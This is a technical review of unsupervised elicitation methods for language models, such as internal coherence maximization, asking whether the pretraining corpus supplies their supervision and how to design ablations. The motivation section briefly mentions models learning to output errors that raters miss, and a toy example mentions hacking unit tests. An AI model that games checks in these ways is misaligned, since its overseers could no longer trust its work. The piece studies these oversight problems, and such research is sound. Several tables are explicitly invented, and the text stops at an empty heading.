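# Experiments that test whether pretraining supplies the supervision in unsupervised alignment

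## Unsupervised elicitation and the claim that pretraining supplies its supervision

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers first train it solely to make these predictions more accurate, using a very large body of writing called the pretraining corpus. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on a worksheet. Developers therefore usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples until it performs the task they want. Most of these examples come from people, who write good answers for the model to imitate or mark which of two answers is better.

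Unsupervised elicitation gets a base model to perform a task using the model's own outputs and no externally supplied labels. A label is the verdict attached to an example, such as "true", "false" or "the better of the two". Some unsupervised methods perform nearly as well as fine-tuning on a benchmark's correct labels, known as golden labels. If nobody told the model which answers were right, the obvious place it could have learned this is the pretraining corpus, which contains an enormous amount of written human judgement.

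People want such methods because human labels fail in predictable ways. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points to two of them. A model that imitates people may reproduce their errors, and a model that learns to write what people rate highly may output errors the raters cannot detect. The problem with ratings grows as models improve. A reviewer who cannot find the flaw in a proof will approve it, and training on that approval favours the flaws that reviewers miss.

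Burns and colleagues proposed looking for the answer in the network's internal activations. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes pairs of contradictory statements and finds a direction in the activations that gives the two statements in each pair confident, opposite scores. CCS did moderately better than asking the model, but much worse than training on correct labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which closed most of the remaining gap. Much of the present argument is about why ICM did so well.

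### How internal coherence maximization works

ICM starts from unlabelled examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each a claim that could be true or false, such as a worked solution to a maths problem or a statement that chatbot answer A is more helpful than answer B. The task is to pick a label $y_i$ for every claim so that the labels are coherent with one another, and ICM scores a labelled set $D$ on this coherence.

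Most of the score comes from mutual predictability. For each example, the base model gets a prompt that contains all the other examples with their current labels, followed by the example in question, and the method records the probability that the model gives to that example's own label. The logarithms of these probabilities are then added up:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_{i} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

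The sum is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can pick up from the rest of the set. Unfortunately "everything is true" is also such a rule, and a very easy one to pick up. Hence the consistency penalty, which counts contradictions:

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the two labels contradict each other and 0 if they do not. The rules behind $c$ are crude. Two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be true, and "A is better than B" excludes "B is better than A". The combined score is

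$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

with the weight $\alpha$ set to 50 at first and lowered to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels.

Two thousand examples have too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM uses a search based on simulated annealing, an optimisation technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution, especially early on. It picks 8 examples, labels them at random, and then repeats a short cycle. In each cycle, it draws an example, strongly favouring unlabelled ones that are logically related to those already in the set, and assigns the label to which the base model gives the higher probability. If this creates a contradiction, it goes through the consistent ways of labelling the two clashing examples and keeps the one that scores best. It then computes the change $\Delta$ in $U$. The new set replaces the old one if it scores higher,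 and if it scores lower, replaces it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. The search takes an average of two to four cycles per example. Afterwards the researchers fine-tune the base model on the resulting labels and test it on examples held back from the search.

Starting from 8 labels is a compromise. With no labelled examples, the model does little better than guess, and with random labels on the whole dataset, the search tends to get stuck. Whether the 8 labels are correct hardly matters. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all 8 wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately. Something other than the starting labels therefore pulls the search towards the right answers.

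A four-item example from the paper makes it easier to see what does the pulling. The claims are:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small automatic checks on a program, and hacking them means passing them without doing the work. Four claims can be labeled true or false in sixteen ways. The consistency rule requires claims 1 and 2 to differ, and claims 3 and 4 to differ, which leaves four labelings. Two of these are mixed. In one, honesty and hacking the tests both count as harmless, and in the other, lying and correct code do. Neither is easy to predict for a model that has some notion of harmlessness. The remaining two are False, True, False, True, which is correct, and True, False, True, False, which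 reverses every label.

Logic cannot choose between those two, since both are free of contradiction and each follows one rule throughout. The paper's explanation is that the base model gives more probability to claims 2 and 4 both being true than to both being false. In other words, the choice depends on what the word "harmless" already means to the model. Some invented probabilities show how the arithmetic goes with $\alpha = 50$ and natural logarithms:

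| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three (invented) | $\alpha\mathcal{P}_\theta$ | Penalty | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The penalty in the last row is 4 because the double sum counts each of the two contradictions twice. That row still has the best score, which is a weakness of the scoring method, so ICM repairs contradictions during the search instead of relying on the penalty to prevent them. Wen and colleagues found that without the consistency rules, the search almost always ended in this kind of degenerate labelling on one of their datasets, but rarely on another.

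### What it achieved

The main tests used three public benchmarks. In GSM8K, the model labels proposed solutions to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. In TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it judges whether each of several candidate answers is true. In Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. The base models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and with 70 billion for the other two. With no examples in the prompt, they scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, where guessing gives 50%. The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning, in per cent, and includes labels from the commercial chat model GPT-4o as a further comparison.

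| Benchmark | ICM labels | Comparison labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 |

People tend to quote the Alpaca row because ICM beats human labels there. The human training labels came from one annotator per item, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. So the model learned a small panel's preferences better from its own labels than from a single annotator's. This is useful, but the test can't show that a model has surpassed human opinion, because human opinion determines which answers count as correct.

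Wen and colleagues also checked whether label errors simply matter little on these benchmarks. They randomly corrupted correct labels to match ICM's accuracy, then used each set of labels in prompts. ICM's labels did substantially better every time. They guess that ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task, unlike random mistakes.

A follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), makes the case for the base model as the source of supervision much stronger, and makes ICM look less special. Putting a few examples with random labels into the prompt was enough on its own to recover between 53% and 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many examples with golden labels. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so whatever closed that part of the gap was already in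 the model, and the examples only helped bring it out by showing what the task looks like. Adding two of ICM's ingredients, repeated relabelling and the consistency rules, raised the recovered share to between 83% and 100%, without any explicit search for mutual predictability.

The same researchers found that the match with golden labels holds only for small training sets. With roughly 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained about 10 percentage points, while their unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. (They did not test ICM at that size.) They think that large training runs teach the model something new, which sounds right. It also changes how one should read the original result, because if 2,000 golden labels mostly bring out what a base model can already do, a method that brings out the same thing without labels will naturally match them.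 The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and the original settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the batch was finished. This makes the exact ICM figures less certain, but the broad finding that base models need few labels or none on these benchmarks does not depend on ICM, since methods that use less compute show it too.

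Wen and colleagues also tried the method at commercial scale, on Claude 4 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main models. They applied one task description, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B", to 5,000 pairs of responses. Because long conversations do not fit into a prompt, they labeled the pairs with a variant of ICM that fine-tunes the model on part of the data to relabel the rest. They trained a reward model, a network that scores answers, on these labels, and then used reinforcement learning to train an assistant to get high scores from it. A second assistant was trained the same way, but with a reward model trained on production-grade human labels. An existing reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, evaluated both assistants.

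On average, the two assistants performed equally well. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect that the human labels were of higher quality. The reward model trained on ICM labels did worse on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two hard test sets, where most reward models scored close to chance, the one trained on human labels reached 66%. With an older and weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM had done slightly better than human labels, and in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on that earlier work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported an assistant that beat its human-supervised counterpart. ICM's advantage over good human labels therefore shrank as the base model improved, though two models are little evidence of a trend.

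### Elicited, or supervised in advance

Wen and colleagues take these results to mean that pretrained models "have already learned rich representations about important human concepts", including truthfulness and helpfulness, so developers should only need to elicit these concepts in fine-tuning, not teach them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, extend this view to ethics. They ran ICM on four open models with a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements. For every model, ICM's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time. They conclude that a substantial part of moral reasoning ability may be intrinsic to pretrained models and available without explicit human supervision.

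"Intrinsic" is an odd word for a base model's capacity to reproduce everyday moral judgement, because people's own judgements may have helped produce it. One of the benchmarks draws some of its cases from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, ask whether they were in the wrong, and get a vote. A wide sample of the web used to train a model may well include thousands of such cases with the verdicts attached.

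Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, say that the supervision in unsupervised elicitation is "already embedded in the pretrained prior". The prior is the set of probabilities that a model gives to possible sets of answers before elicitation begins. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of each answer given those before it. ICM's mutual predictability is closely related, but it conditions each answer on all the others. On this account, the search for coherent labels uses no supervision, but the pipeline as a whole is semi-supervised, meaning that it learns from some labelled data and a lot of unlabelled data. The pretraining corpus serves as the labelled data. They also prove theorems about which prior works best.

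Wen and colleagues call their method unsupervised because nobody supplies labels while it runs, while Qiu and colleagues call the pipeline semi-supervised because of the pretraining that came before. These descriptions can both be true, but they lead to different expectations about what happens when the corpus changes. If the corpus acts as the labelled part of the data, removing the relevant text should reduce performance much as removing labels would.

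Lao (2026) makes a version of the same argument about computer vision in *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*. Lao argues that even unlabeled photographs reflect human decisions, because people choose to centre the object in the frame and choose which pictures go into a dataset. An image search for cups, for example, returns mostly cups with the handle on the right. Training objectives also contain human choices. A common one teaches the network to treat a picture and its mirror image as the same thing, which is harmless for pictures of cats but harmful for road signs. Lao's best evidence concerns DINO, a family of image models trained without labels. Their accuracy on a standard test rose as developers added more pictures centred on a single object, and dropped when the added pictures were more generic. Lao accepts the use of such data but proposes that researchers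 who call a method unsupervised disclose which pretrained models and curated data it relies on.

The argument is in one respect stronger for text than for images. A photographer hints at what matters through framing, whereas a fact-checker or a teacher marking homework writes that a claim is false. But Lao also grants that some of the structure in unlabelled data comes from geometry and motion, not human preference. Similarly, if most of the sums in a text corpus are correct, that reflects arithmetic at least as much as people's opinions about it. It is harder to say the same of helpfulness.

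Defenders of the word "unsupervised" have two replies. One is that predicting text differs from receiving verdicts, because nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as true. As EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out, people often say false things, so the most likely continuation of a text need not be the most truthful one, and a model that continues a flat-earther's essay in character has made a good prediction. This reply is correct about the training objective but less convincing about the corpus, which contains verdicts as ordinary text, such as "that's wrong" or "the correct answer is 12". To predict such sentences well, a model must at least sometimes work out which claims and answers are correct.

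The other reply is that human judgement did come in through the corpus, but that this need not matter. Human labels are a problem because they limit what training can achieve, so the human origin of text is harmless if text does not impose the same limit. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the best-known argument that it does not. The internet probably contains a list in which each entry is the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model would have to factor the product to predict the primes, which is far harder. Predicting text can therefore require more ability than its writers had. Burns had argued in 2022, in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and may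 recover superhuman beliefs. Wen, ICM's first author, has likewise written in a forum comment that such methods "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime".

The argument from prime numbers establishes that pretraining does not cap ability at the human level. Elicitation also requires that a search for coherent labels find what the model represents as true, even when people believe something else. A strong model would also represent human beliefs, since it has to predict people, and the search could find those instead because they are mostly coherent and the corpus is full of them. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to get superhuman knowledge out of very powerful models, because some consistent and salient human beliefs may be wrong. Most of the benchmarks used so far cannot settle this. ICM did outperform human annotators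 at guessing an author's gender from blog posts, but people have written about the answers to GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, or about very similar questions. In 2023, Collin Burns and other researchers worried that this "pretraining leakage" makes such tasks easier to elicit than the ones that will eventually matter.

### Four things that pretraining might supply

"Pretraining supplies the supervision" could mean several things, and an experiment that tests one of them may leave the rest untouched.

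The pretraining corpus might supply the concept of correctness. A model must represent the difference between correct and incorrect solutions in some form to sort them. It may have learned this difference from text in which people draw the distinction, or from regularities that no writer was trying to teach. If the model lacked the concept, ICM would probably divide the examples in some other coherent way, or find no coherent division.

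The corpus might instead supply the link between the concept and a word. The four claims about lying and test-hacking depend on this link. A model could separate honesty and correct code from lying and test-hacking without representing which side is called "harmless". Under *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the forum post that announced ICM, a commenter who had been replicating the work credited much of its success to consistency and to "semantic anchors", meaning words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts. CCS has no such anchor. Its training objective treats true and false symmetrically, so it finds a direction but cannot determine which end is which. Researchers customarily report whichever of the two readings is more accurate, which requires labels. If the link were missing, accuracy would be far below chance about as often as far above it.

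Salience is another possibility. A feature is salient if the model readily uses it to sort examples when nobody says which feature to use. A model may have the concept and the word and still sort by something else. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this on political statements with two unrelated labels, factual correctness and political leaning. Every method they tried gave labels that followed political leaning when the prompt asked about it, and nearly every method still did so when the prompt asked about factual correctness. They got a milder effect with GSM8K by adding to each problem a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points with this change, compared with under 5 for extra punctuation and under 2 for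 a change of tense.

They did not run ICM itself, which takes a lot of compute, but they did include a lighter related method that relabels examples over several rounds. Their results show that a model can have a concept without that concept being salient. The model plainly still understood arithmetic after a character voiced an opinion. ICM's known failure to elicit an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun looks similar, since any base model can recognise the word. Truth may therefore stand out on the standard benchmarks because of how often, and in what settings, people write about it. It may also stand out because the benchmarks contain little else for a model to pick up on.

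The corpus might also contain the answers. GSM8K and TruthfulQA have been public since 2021, and a model that has memorised them could answer correctly without a concept of correctness. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's corpus, so their evidence against this is indirect. They note that the base models scored near chance when asked directly, that the tasks were formatted differently from the published versions, and that other researchers had found signs of leaked benchmark data in the Qwen models but none in Llama.

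The first of these points is weaker than it looks. Elicitation assumes that a base model's direct answers understate what it contains, and this must include memorised answers. Changing the format does little to rule out memory, since someone who remembers that the answer is 12 can also say whether a solution ending in 12 is correct. The better argument is the assistant, because the production data behind it was not in Claude 4 Sonnet's corpus. This rules out memory of those particular items, but the concept, the word and the salience could all have come from other text.

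Three kinds of experiment can test these possibilities. In corpus ablation, researchers remove the material about some concept from a corpus, train a model from scratch on what remains, and check whether the model can still draw the distinction. In comparisons between base models, they apply the same elicitation method to strong models, weaker models and untrained networks with random weights to see how the result depends on pretraining. In tasks without textual precedent, they ask for a distinction that nothing in the corpus states, labels or exemplifies, so the model cannot rely on a written verdict.

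## What to measure, and which other human inputs to subtract

All three designs need a measure that falls when a model gets less help from its pretraining corpus. Comparing a model's accuracy without correct labels to its accuracy with them is more useful than measuring accuracy alone. A model trained on less mathematics will judge solutions less well whether its labels come from a search or from an answer key, so a low score alone isn't enough to identify what went wrong.

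### The performance gap recovered

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the paper in which Collin Burns and other researchers raised the worry about pretraining leakage, introduced a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR). In their experiments a small model labelled examples and a large model trained on those labels. PGR was the share of the distance covered between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy that the large model reached with correct labels. For unsupervised elicitation the formula stays the same, but the floor becomes the accuracy of the same model before elicitation:

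$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{unsupervised}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{golden}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

A PGR of 0 means elicitation gained nothing, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as golden labels. ICM's accuracy on GSM8K was 77.0%, against 78.1% with golden labels and a floor of 48%, so its PGR is 29.0/30.1, or about 0.96. The same calculation gives 0.97 on TruthfulQA. It gives 1.16 on Alpaca because the comparison labels there came from single annotators and are not a real upper limit on performance.

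The measured floor can vary between studies of the same task. On guessing an author's gender, Wen and colleagues found a floor of about 65% and a ceiling of about 80%. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated the measurement and got about 75% and 78%, which shrank the gap from 15 points to 3. They suspect that the prompt format caused the difference. The prompts in ICM's public code ended in a space. Llama's tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model predicts, normally attaches a space to the start of the next word, so a separate space is rare in ordinary text except before a number. When a prompt about the capital of France ended in a space, the model gave a distance in kilometres. Deleting the space raised the floor slightly and helped more when the prompt contained examples.

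The floor has little effect on PGR when a method nearly reaches the ceiling. If the floor on GSM8K were 60% instead of 48%, ICM's PGR would only drop from 0.96 to 0.94. The effect is much larger for a method that closes only about half the gap between floor and ceiling, as a method applied to a model pretrained on an altered corpus might well do.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows". That is a loose intuition, since training on golden labels can also add knowledge, as the gain of about 10 points with 30,000 of them showed. If training on more golden labels raised the GSM8K ceiling to 88% and ICM stayed at 77%, ICM's PGR would be 0.73. This is a hypothetical calculation, but it shows that "matches golden labels" is a claim about a particular number of golden labels.

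PGR also becomes erratic when the floor and ceiling are close. In one experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the floor was 11.4% and the ceiling 19.6%. Variants of one method scored between 12.0% and 21.8%, so their PGR ranged from 7% to 127%. If the floor is above the ceiling, PGR is meaningless, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid. Researchers should therefore always report the floor, ceiling and method accuracies next to the PGR.

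### An invented corpus ablation

Suppose researchers filter a corpus to remove text in which people call a piece of mathematics right or wrong, such as marked homework, corrections and answer keys. They train one model on the full corpus, one on the filtered corpus, and one on the corpus with the same amount of text removed at random. This third condition, the matched random removal, shows the effect of losing that much text regardless of its content. The table adds a less precise filter that also removed most of the arithmetic. All the figures are invented.

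| Model | Floor | Unsupervised | Golden | PGR | PGR if the ceiling stays at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 50 | 78 | 80 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Random removal | 50 | 77 | 79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Concept removed | 50 | 53 | 72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic removed too | 50 | 54 | 55 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The last column shows why researchers must measure the ceiling again on every altered model. Scored against the intact model's ceiling, the bottom two rows both seem to show that elicitation depended on the removed text, but their own ceilings differ. After the careful filter, 2,000 correct labels still bring the model to 72%, so it can do the task when told what the task is. After the clumsy filter, even correct labels hardly help. The PGR of 0.80 in that row is 80% of a five-point gap, which is almost no evidence about where the supervision comes from. Researchers must also measure the floor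 again, because an altered model may respond differently to the bare question.

Researchers therefore hope to see a large fall in PGR with a ceiling that stays high, and no such fall after random removal. Even this result is ambiguous. The ceiling of 72% could mean that the model still has the concept and the labels only show it which concept to use, or that the model lost the concept and relearned it from 2,000 labels. A learning curve would help distinguish these explanations. If 8 or 16 golden labels bring the altered model most of the way to 72%, it probably had the concept all along, and the filter removed the concept's name or made it less salient. If accuracy climbs slowly over hundreds of labels, relearning is more likely.

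The results should also include individual runs, because an average can hide differences between them. If the filter removed only the link between the concept and the word "correct", some runs would end near 78% and others, with the labels reversed, near 22%. Their average would be close to 50%, but this is a very different finding from every run ending at 50%.

### How far chance could move these numbers

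For a test of $n$ independent items on which a model has accuracy $p$, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. With 1,000 items this is 3.1 percentage points at an accuracy of 50% and 2.6 points at 78%. PGR combines three such errors. If $R$ is the PGR and the three scores are independent, the usual approximation for a ratio gives

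$$\text{SE}(R) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{unsup}}^2 + R^2\,\text{SE}_{\text{golden}}^2 + (1-R)^2\,\text{SE}_{\text{floor}}^2}}{A_{\text{golden}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

In the invented example, the intact model's PGR is then 0.93 ± 0.12 and the concept-removed model's is 0.14 ± 0.19, so the two clearly differ. The bottom row's PGR is 0.80 ± 0.80, though the approximation breaks down there because the five-point gap has a margin of 4.4 points. Even between two models with large gaps, a drop from 0.93 to 0.80 would be within the noise.

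Researchers can narrow these margins with little extra work by testing both models on the same items and analysing the differences item by item. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across items, the margin on the difference between two scores near 50% falls from 4.4 points to 3.1. But related items widen the margins. Miller found that the true standard error on one reading test, with many questions per passage, was three times the naive one. TruthfulQA also has related items, since each question has several answers. If 1,000 items came in groups of four and a model always got a whole group right or wrong, the test would contain only 250 independent observations, and the margin would double from 3.1 points to 6.2.

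Wen and colleagues' result of 77.0 ± 0.8 on GSM8K has a much smaller margin because it reflects the spread across three runs on one set of questions. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeating a run on the same questions cannot measure the noise from the choice of questions.

Using more test questions does not reduce the effect of chance in pretraining. A network starts from random weights and receives its text in random order, so two models trained on the same corpus differ. If an ablation trains only one model per corpus, a difference between the models may be due to chance, however precisely each is measured. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores ranged from 0.2 points on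 a large commonsense benchmark to more than 2 points on one with 100 items. They advise looking for differences larger than this when comparing pretraining datasets. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports swings of 2 to 4 points for models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

Averages over many benchmarks are steadier, but single effects can still change sign. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score of an unmodified 3-billion-parameter model stayed between 54.0% and 54.5% over three random seeds, but the treatment's effect on a grammar test went from −0.3 to +0.9. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty small pretraining runs and found them highly consistent apart from some outliers. With only one model per corpus, researchers could not tell whether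 a model was an outlier.

All of this concerns ordinary benchmark accuracy, and PGR may well vary more from one pretraining run to the next, since a search for labels can collapse or come out reversed. Three runs per corpus seems a reasonable minimum, with a fresh random draw of text for each matched removal. Three runs would easily be enough to detect the invented fall from 77% to 53%, but detecting a fall of 3 points would take many more.

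### Task wording and examples

Even a well-measured PGR can overstate how much supervision the corpus supplied, because people also provide information during elicitation. When Wen and colleagues announced ICM, they wrote that it "does not obviate the need for human input", such as a task description or a written constitution. Some of these inputs carry far more information than others, so it's best to consider them one at a time.

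Every item in Alpaca contains the claim that one response is "more helpful and harmless" than the other, followed by the words "I think this Claim is", so a person has already chosen the concept and named it about 2,000 times. The floor also includes human work, because Wen and colleagues measured it with a highly optimised prompt designed to make base models behave like assistants. Such wording can pick out one of the distinctions the model is already able to make, but it cannot tell the model which of two responses is better. Its effect cannot be subtracted as a fixed amount because it depends on pretraining: "harmless" is only useful to a model that has learned the word. A direct check would replace the word with an invented one and measure how much accuracy each model loses.

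Examples in the prompt can also raise accuracy, even when their labels are random. In Shrivastava and colleagues' tests on Alpaca, one randomly labeled example brought accuracy to within a point of that achieved with golden-labeled examples. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy about 10 and 13 points above the floor, respectively. Fine-tuning on labels the model produced with such prompts closed 62% to 96% of the gap to fine-tuning on golden labels. On the gender task, however, the model did much worse with randomly labeled examples than with the question alone.

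On GSM8K, the model's accuracy plateaued at about 61% when prompted with randomly labeled examples, but reached about 68% with golden labels. Random labels therefore recover close to 60% of the gap to the prompting ceiling of 68%, but less than 40% of the gap to ICM's fine-tuned ceiling of 78%. A PGR is hard to interpret without knowing whether its ceiling comes from prompting or fine-tuning.

It would be sensible to report two floors for every model, one with the question alone and one with randomly labelled examples added. The difference shows how much the model gains from learning what the task looks like. If an intact model gains 10 points from the examples and a concept-removed model gains nothing from the same ones, a confusing prompt is no longer a good explanation for the second model's failure.

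### Consistency rules, and a leak in TruthfulQA

Consistency rules are simple but informative. In Alpaca, the rule halves the number of labels the model has to get right on its own, because each claim's label determines the label of the mirrored claim. In GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues also gave the same label to all solutions that reach the same number. They took the model's answers to the bare question, kept the most confident one for each problem, and changed the others to be consistent with it. Fine-tuning on these labels nearly matched golden labels on both benchmarks, without examples or search.

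Both rules follow from the form of the items, so a person can apply them without knowing any answers. For TruthfulQA, however, Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the grouping used the golden labels. The model had to give two answers to the same question the same label if their golden labels matched, and different labels if they didn't. For a question with six answers, this cuts the possible labellings from 64 to 2, so the model only has to recognise one answer as plainly true or false to label all six.

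One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host the national government. The candidates London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same golden label, so the model may call all four true or all four false. The four answers contradict one another, so they cannot all be true, and a model that detects this gets all four labels right without any knowledge of the cities.

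It is unclear how much of ICM's 91% on TruthfulQA comes from this leak, but it is probably not most of it. When Wen and colleagues ran the search without any consistency rule, the TruthfulQA results were only moderately worse. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that enforcing the leaky rule on the model's direct answers was not enough to match golden labels on TruthfulQA, though rules without the leak were enough on the other two benchmarks. Still, the PGR of 0.97 on TruthfulQA is not a clean measurement of what a model does without labels, and GSM8K is the better benchmark for the question about pretraining.

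A leak like this can distort an ablation even if every model gets the same one. Suppose a question has five answers with a known grouping, a model judges each answer correctly 70% of the time with independent errors, and a majority vote settles the group. Accuracy would rise to 84%, while a weaker model that starts at 55% would only reach 59%. The same rule would widen a difference of 15 points to about 24, and the researchers would attribute the whole difference to the missing text. Consistency rules that leak nothing can amplify a difference in the same way. The remedy is to run every model both with and without the rules.

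### What the search itself contributes

Relabelling is the part of ICM that involves the fewest human decisions, and Shrivastava and colleagues tested a simplified form of it called bootstrapping. The model first answers a random subset of the training items from the bare question alone. Some of those answers become labelled examples in the prompt for a new subset, and the new answers become examples in a longer prompt, up to a limit of 128 examples. Accuracy on GSM8K took two rounds to rise much. Accuracy on TruthfulQA improved with each round, and Alpaca had little room for improvement. Choosing only the most confident answers as examples made little difference after several rounds.

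With the consistency rules added, fine-tuning on bootstrapped labels recovered 91% to 99% of the gap. Wen and colleagues had called mutual predictability the most important term in ICM's success. After seeing these follow-up experiments, the researcher who posted the announcement of ICM added a note doubting that mutual predictability contributes much. The two views are closer than they sound, since relabelling can raise mutual predictability without directly optimizing for it. The dispute matters little to the question about pretraining, because relabelling and mutual predictability both draw on the model's own outputs. But people supply the consistency rules, which turned out to matter a great deal.

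ICM's comparison with randomly corrupted labels already showed that accuracy alone doesn't explain how well its labels work. The 8 starting labels don't explain it either. On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, random starting labels led to about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Without the consistency rules, the best runs were often just as good, but more runs collapsed.

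None of these controls changes what the model learned in pretraining, so they cannot by themselves test the claim about pretraining. They would be informative if repeated on an altered model. If a concept-removed model fails with random starting labels but recovers with 8 correct ones, the filter removed whatever leads the search to the right distinction but left the distinction itself in the model.

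Someone also has to decide when to stop the search, and that choice can greatly affect the result. When Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM, they saw a collapse on Alpaca and a milder decline on the gender task, where label accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. They reasonably declined to report the peaks, because finding a peak requires correct labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Repeating the search many times is also slow, because the computation grows with the square of the number of labels. Labelling 256 items with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. An ablation with several models and several runs of each may have to use bootstrapping for this reason alone.

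With more than 30,000 training examples, the versions that relabelled the data as they trained often fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes. Fixing the labels in advance prevented this, but the models did no better than with small training sets. More unlabelled data therefore did not make up for the lack of labels in these experiments, and researchers should use the same amount for every model they compare.

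### The balance of the dataset

Researchers also choose the items in the training set, usually so that about half are correct, and they need golden labels to do this. Shrivastava and colleagues' methods assume the same balance, since they fill their prompts with equal numbers of true and false examples.

Canavan and colleagues tested how much balance matters by varying the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. They trained CCS and a related method based on principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the direction along which the activations of contradictory statements differ most. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a correct test solution above an incorrect one. Compared with training on a balanced set, both methods did significantly worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well or better when every one was incorrect.

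The second result is strange. Before training, both methods subtract the average activation of all statements ending in "true" from each of those statements, and do the same for "false", so that the probe does not simply detect the last word. If every solution is wrong, then every statement ending in "true" is false and every statement ending in "false" is true, so the subtraction should remove the information about correctness along with the word. Evidently it does not, and the researchers do not explain why all-correct sets behave differently. Balance is therefore not always necessary, but nobody can yet predict when it is. On a dataset of computer commands, where 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones more than 75% of the time.

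They did not run ICM, which needs particular care here because its degenerate solution, giving every item the same label, would score 100% on a training set of only incorrect solutions. Label accuracy on an unbalanced set can therefore look excellent even when the model has no concept of correctness, and only a balanced test set would expose this.

The probes in this experiment also received some help from golden labels. Canavan and colleagues used the network layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K and, as is customary, reported the more accurate of the two readings of each direction. This is harmless for comparing methods, but using labels to choose the reading supplies the link between direction and meaning that an ablation might want to test.

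### What each design must hold fixed

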